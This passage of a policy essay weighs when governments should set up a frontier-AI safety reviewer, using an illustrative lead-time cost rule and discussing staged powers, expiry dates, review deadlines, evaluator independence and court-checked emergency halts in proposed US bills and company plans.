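Only the EU's threshold clearly applies, and partly by luck, because the amount of computing is unrelated to the extra training in biology. The project still carries a realistic risk as defined here, because the harm would be serious, the route is plausible, and the company's own trial provides evidence for one step in that route. A screening question about whether the model helps novices with dangerous biology would have revealed the risk immediately.

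Suppose a company with $20 billion in revenue trains a model using 2 × 10²⁶ operations. The model works in more languages than its predecessors but is no better at anything dangerous than models anyone can already download. It meets the European, Californian and New York thresholds, although nobody can describe a new way it could lead to serious harm. A screener could ask for the test results, confirm that the model is no better at anything dangerous, and let the project go ahead without a full review.

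The measurable thresholds are therefore more useful for deciding which projects a screener must look at than which ones are dangerous. Crossing any of them could trigger a closer look, as could an answer on the form. A full review would follow if the screener found a plausible way for the project to cause serious harm. In the start-up's case, the screener wouldn't have to work out which of the three experts is right, because their disagreement is itself a reason to investigate further before launch.

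## When should a reviewer be set up and given power?

Delaying the creation of a reviewer by a year saves a year's costs but adds a year without a working reviewer. Comparing the two gives a simple rule for when to start. The rule is only an illustration, but it shows which facts the decision depends on.

### The lead-time rule

Let c be the yearly cost of the reviewer, including the burden on harmless projects. Let p be the chance that the first dangerous launch falls in the year left uncovered, D the harm it would do, and r the share of that harm that review would prevent. A year's delay saves c and loses p × r × D on average, so work should start once

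p × r × D ≥ c

The right value of p is the one for the year when the reviewer would be ready, not today's, because nobody can put a competent reviewer in place today.

Suppose the reviewer costs $50 million a year and would prevent a fifth of a $100 billion harm. It is then worth its cost once p, the chance of the harm, reaches 0.25% a year. If p is 0.05% now and doubles every year, and the reviewer takes three years to set up, p will be 0.4% when the reviewer is ready, so work should start now. A reviewer started a year ago would have been ready when p was only 0.2%, so it was right to wait.

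A government that ignored the lead time and waited for p itself to pass 0.25% would start three years from now. Its reviewer would be ready in the sixth year, and the chance of a dangerous launch in the three extra years without review would be 0.4%, 0.8% and 1.6%. The government would save $150 million but lose $560 million on average.

If D is only $1 billion, the trigger is 25% a year. At the same rate of doubling, p would take about nine years to reach that, so work on the reviewer could wait about six years. Damage above $1 billion also counts as catastrophic under California's law and under *The FRONTIER Act* (2026), the bill text from Representative Trahan's office. A harm just above that level would therefore have to be quite likely before it justified a $50 million reviewer.

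The start date also depends on the reviewer's budget. FedScoop reported that the House draft of June 2026 would have authorised $100 million a year for the federal testing centre. With r and D at their first values, that cost raises the trigger to 0.5% and delays the start by a year. At the centre's regular budget of $10 million, the trigger is 0.05%, though a body that small probably could not prevent a fifth of the harm.

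### Problems with the rule

Both p and D are guesses. If p is growing steadily, a mistake about its present level matters less than a mistake about its growth rate. If the true level is a tenth of the estimate, the government should start a little over three years later. But if p stays at 0.05%, the $50 million reviewer is never worth its cost, and if p quadruples every year, the government should have started a year ago. Officials would probably learn more from tracking how fast dangerous abilities improve than from arguing about how dangerous they are now.

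Waiting may also lead to a better design (a form of option value), and the rule can count this as an extra cost of starting early. If another year of study would save $40 million in later changes, the trigger rises to 0.45% and the start is a year later. The benefit of waiting applies mainly to things that are hard to change, such as a licensing procedure. A team of testers can change its methods as it goes, and would do much of the studying itself.

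The rule works worst when D is enormous. If D is $100 trillion, roughly what the world economy produces in a year, the trigger is one in 400,000 a year. Nobody can distinguish that probability from one in four million, so the rule would support a reviewer for any technology about which someone can describe a global disaster. Estimating r more carefully helps, because a small advisory body might prevent almost none of such a disaster. If r is one in a thousand, the trigger goes back up to 0.05%, but that value of r is also a guess.

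A government could instead fix a total budget for such reviewers and spend it first where p × r × D per dollar looks largest. It would then only need to rank the technologies, and experts who disagree wildly about the odds might still agree on which should come first.

### Separate dates for separate powers

Creating a body, letting it demand information and letting it block a launch have different costs and benefits, so the rule can give a different date for each. The figures below are invented. They again set D at $100 billion, with p starting at 0.05% and doubling every year.

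| Step | Extra yearly cost | Extra share of harm prevented | Trigger | Lead time | When to start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Create a body that studies and advises | $20 million | 5% | 0.4% | 3 years | Now |
| Let it demand information | $40 million | 5% | 0.8% | 2 years | In 2 years |
| Let it block any launch | $500 million | 10% | 5% | 2 years | In 5 years |
| Let it block only launches above a threshold | $100 million | 10% | 1% | 2 years | In 3 years |

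A veto has the biggest downside because it can keep useful products off the market. The last row shows that a narrower veto is worth having two years earlier than a broad one. Both vetoes also depend on the first step, because a body without competent staff might prevent very little harm and still delay everyone.

This is close to the strategy of *Radical Optionality*. Bullock (2026), who wrote that essay with Christoph Winter, sums it up as avoiding over-regulation in the short term while building the capacity to regulate well later. *Radical Optionality* warns that if governments wait until the risks and benefits are unmistakable, "the decisive window for proportionate action will likely have closed". But the table shows that laws have lead times too. In the example, work on a narrow veto should begin when p is 0.4%, when many people would still say the need wasn't clear.

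Lawmakers tend to underestimate these lead times. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* describes a bill that would give the Energy Department 90 days to start a testing programme, while the American and British institutes each took about a year to reach their first test. A law can also grant a power long before anyone can use it. The Institute for Security and Technology cites a 2022 law that requires companies running critical infrastructure to report serious cyber incidents. Four years later, the United States still had not settled which incidents a company must report.

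The heads of three leading AI companies disagree about when to give a reviewer power. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a federal agency that can block releases from the day it is set up. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind would start with voluntary reviews that could become compulsory, and Sam Altman of OpenAI favours a US-led international forum. Anthropic's written proposal (2026) is more tentative than Axios' account of Amodei's view. The company sets out several ways to block or deter unsafe models and says governments could begin with a lighter version and revisit the choice as models improve.

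### Powers that switch on later

Legislators can ease the conflict over timing by passing a law now whose stronger powers take effect only when a condition is met. The condition can be about the danger or the reviewer.

The FAA can restrict a spacecraft's design after a serious accident only if a condition about danger is met. The SpaceShipTwo crash met that condition, but the agency still wrote no new rules on passenger safety, so officials might not use a power that becomes available in this way. A law could instead require a review as soon as a project meets a set condition.

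Hassabis wants a standards body modelled on FINRA, the private organisation that polices American stockbrokers under government supervision. In July 2026 he hoped the body would be working before the end of the year, according to Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026). Developers would at first submit models voluntarily. Models would have to pass the tests to enter the American market only after the tests had proved "effective and robust", he wrote in a passage that SiliconANGLE quotes. OpenAI's plan makes testing compulsory on a similar condition.

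It is sensible to give a reviewer power only once it can do the job, but it may never reach that point. Opponents can deny it money and then point out that it isn't ready. Britain has gone further than any other country in building capacity first. Early in 2025 its government was promising a bill on frontier AI that would build on its institute, according to *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025). By summer 2026 the institute had built that capacity and was respected and influential, but Transformer reported that it still had no direct regulatory powers. A law could deal with this by setting a date on which the power takes effect unless the legislature votes to delay it.

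The lead time also affects where a threshold should be. Suppose a dangerous ability doubles every four months. If a government needs a year to set up a reviewer after a model crosses the threshold, the threshold has to be at one-eighth of the dangerous level. If a standing body needs only two months to investigate, the threshold can be at about 70% of that level. Creating the body early therefore lets a government set a higher threshold and exempt more projects from review.

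Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, recommends such a gap, with developers reporting an ability well before it reaches the level at which they must pause. Developers would report at regular intervals, after set increases in computing power, and whenever a model showed an ability on a list. Companies already had similar rules based on computing power. OpenAI tested again each time effective compute (computing power adjusted for better methods) doubled, Anthropic when it quadrupled, and Google DeepMind when it grew sixfold.

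### Expiry dates

An expiry date makes an early law less risky, because the law ends unless lawmakers renew it. *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* (2026), from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, proposes a scheme for AI that would lapse after nine years unless Congress renewed it. Reviewers would check each part of the scheme at a different time in the later years, so that Congress wouldn't have to judge everything at once.

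Expiry dates have had mixed results. Congress keeps extending the ban on passenger safety rules in spaceflight. Section 702, an American surveillance law, lapsed on 12 June 2026 because Congress was deadlocked, though *June 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and Lennett, 2026) says that intelligence agencies were expected to continue under existing certifications until March 2027. Neither date led to a considered decision. Expiry dates have worked better for the 1992 law on the fees that drug companies pay towards FDA reviews. It expires every five years, and Congress has always renewed it, probably because the agency needs the money and the companies want quick reviews.

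A safety reviewer for AI may have no such alliance behind it, and a deadlock could end its powers just as the danger was growing. It would be safer to make the reviewer and its right to information permanent, and to put an expiry date only on its waiting periods and vetoes, which do the most damage if they turn out to be unnecessary.

### Deadlines for the reviewer

A deadline protects developers from a reviewer who never finishes, but the most important part of the rule is what happens when the reviewer misses it. Under the 1938 drug law, a company could sell a new drug if the FDA didn't object within 60 days. The deadline did no harm in the case of thalidomide because a stubborn FDA reviewer, Frances Kelsey, repeatedly found the application incomplete, which restarted the 60 days and kept the drug off the market.

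Suppose that each year testers can finish 12 reviews and developers submit 20 models. If late reviews count as permission, eight models go out unreviewed every year. If developers have to wait, the backlog after three years is 24 models, or two years' work. Neither default makes up for a shortage of testers. The Institute for Security and Technology suggests a compromise in which a missed deadline triggers a limited extension. The House bill of November 2026 allows an extension but still treats a late review as permission.

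### Scheduled reassessment

The best-known success of scheduled reassessment is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. It originally required rich countries to halve their use of the main chemicals by the late 1990s. It also required governments to reassess the limits at least every four years from 1990, using the latest science. In 1990 they agreed to phase the chemicals out completely, and in 1992 they brought the date forward. Because the first limits didn't have to be final, governments could adopt them while the science was still uncertain.

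Anthropic proposes that an agency review at least once a year which developers its rules cover. ARI's plan would update safety standards on a fixed cycle, but regulators could never lower the required level of safety or remove a type of risk from the list. This would prevent companies from gradually weakening the rules, but it would deal poorly with a false alarm. The NIH could relax its own guidelines on recombinant DNA, while relaxing the rules under ARI's plan might require Congress to change the law or let it expire.

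### Money and appointments

An evaluator that depends on a developer's fees may lose next year's work if it finds fault. ARI would send all fees through a fund run by the regulator and cap the share of an evaluator's income from any one developer. The cap couldn't be very low, because the Institute for Security and Technology counts roughly five frontier developers. An evaluator with five equal clients and no other work would get 20% of its income from each.

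The choice of evaluator matters as much as the payment. Anthropic worries that companies will look for the least demanding evaluator, and suggests that agencies rate evaluators and assign the best ones at random in high-stakes cases. In the last phase of ARI's plan, the developer would choose one evaluator for each type of risk and the government would assign another. A large difference between their findings would prompt an inquiry. Comparing findings would not reveal a problem if both evaluators were lenient, so government staff would always do some of the examinations themselves. According to *Congress moves at tech pace*, the FRONTIER Act would require Congress's audit office to report every year on whether the auditors were still independent of the industry.

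Because there are so few developers, a government could do all the testing itself. The Institute for Security and Technology thinks this might be quicker to set up and easier to keep independent than a new private market. MeriTalk reports that Josh Gottheimer, a sponsor of the November bill, says private testers also lack the necessary security clearances.

The testing body Hassabis proposes would get its money from the companies it tested. Fortune's *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis FINRA for AI proposal gains momentum* (2026) calls the idea politically astute, because an administration that dislikes licensing might accept a body at arm's length from the government. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* argues that a well-chosen board probably isn't enough to keep such a body independent. It recommends that institutions with a record of serving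 the public carry out the tests, and that companies promise several years of both funding and access to their models in the same agreement, so that they couldn't quietly drop either one.

Government reviewers need protection too, mainly from other parts of the government, as the White House's treatment of the American centre showed. Congress could give the director a fixed term, set the budget for several years at a time and require publication, though American courts may limit Congress's power to protect an official from the president. But distance from politicians can reduce a reviewer's influence. The British institute's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, is also the prime minister's adviser on AI, which may help explain why other officials listen to the institute.

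Strict rules on conflicts of interest could exclude the people a reviewer needs most, since hardly anyone outside the leading companies has built a frontier model. A ban on hiring from developers would have kept out Paul Christiano, the American centre's head of AI safety. It would make more sense to bar staff from cases involving a former employer and make them wait before joining a company they have reviewed.

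### A board that can say no

Hastings-Woodhouse makes one of the most detailed proposals for a board with binding authority, for a hypothetical project in which the US government builds AI that matches human abilities. Congress would create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or reject important decisions, especially training a new model or giving an existing one wider permissions. NASA's quarantine committee had no comparable power over the Moon missions. But the board would work for the same government that was building the AI and wanted to win a race, so the rules for appointing its members would matter even more than they do for a private company.

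Congress has considered other new bodies. A now-defunct bill from December 2024 would have created an AI Safety Review Office and banned deploying risky models, according to AGORA's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). A newer bill would set up an Artificial Intelligence Risk Board (Office of Senator Warner, 2026). Developers would also have to give the National Security Agency their models at least 21 days before release, or pay at least $100,000 for each day a model stayed available, according to PolicyRisk's *Secure A.I. Development Act of 2026* (2026). For a company with $20 billion in annual revenue, the minimum daily fine is less than three minutes of revenue.

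Most recent plans give courts a role in any decision to block a model. The plan that senators discussed in September 2026 would have done this, and would also have let the Commerce Secretary ask developers for proof of reasonable precautions and send in government auditors, according to Reuters' *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). Anthropic suggests that an agency might have to sue before imposing any penalty, with temporary measures allowed if a catastrophe were imminent.

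ARI's version is the most precise. A senior official could immediately halt a model's training, internal use or release, but the order would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The order would then stay in force while the court considered the case, up to a fixed limit. Because of these limits, a mistaken order would do much less harm, so by the lead-time rule a government could justify having the power sooner.

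The court could uphold the order only with substantial evidence that severe harm was happening or about to happen. An ambiguous test result probably wouldn't meet that standard. ARI therefore relies mostly on conditions that each developer would have to write into its own safety plan, under federal standards, before any emergency. If the developer and the government disagreed about whether a safeguard was adequate, the project would stop until they settled the question.
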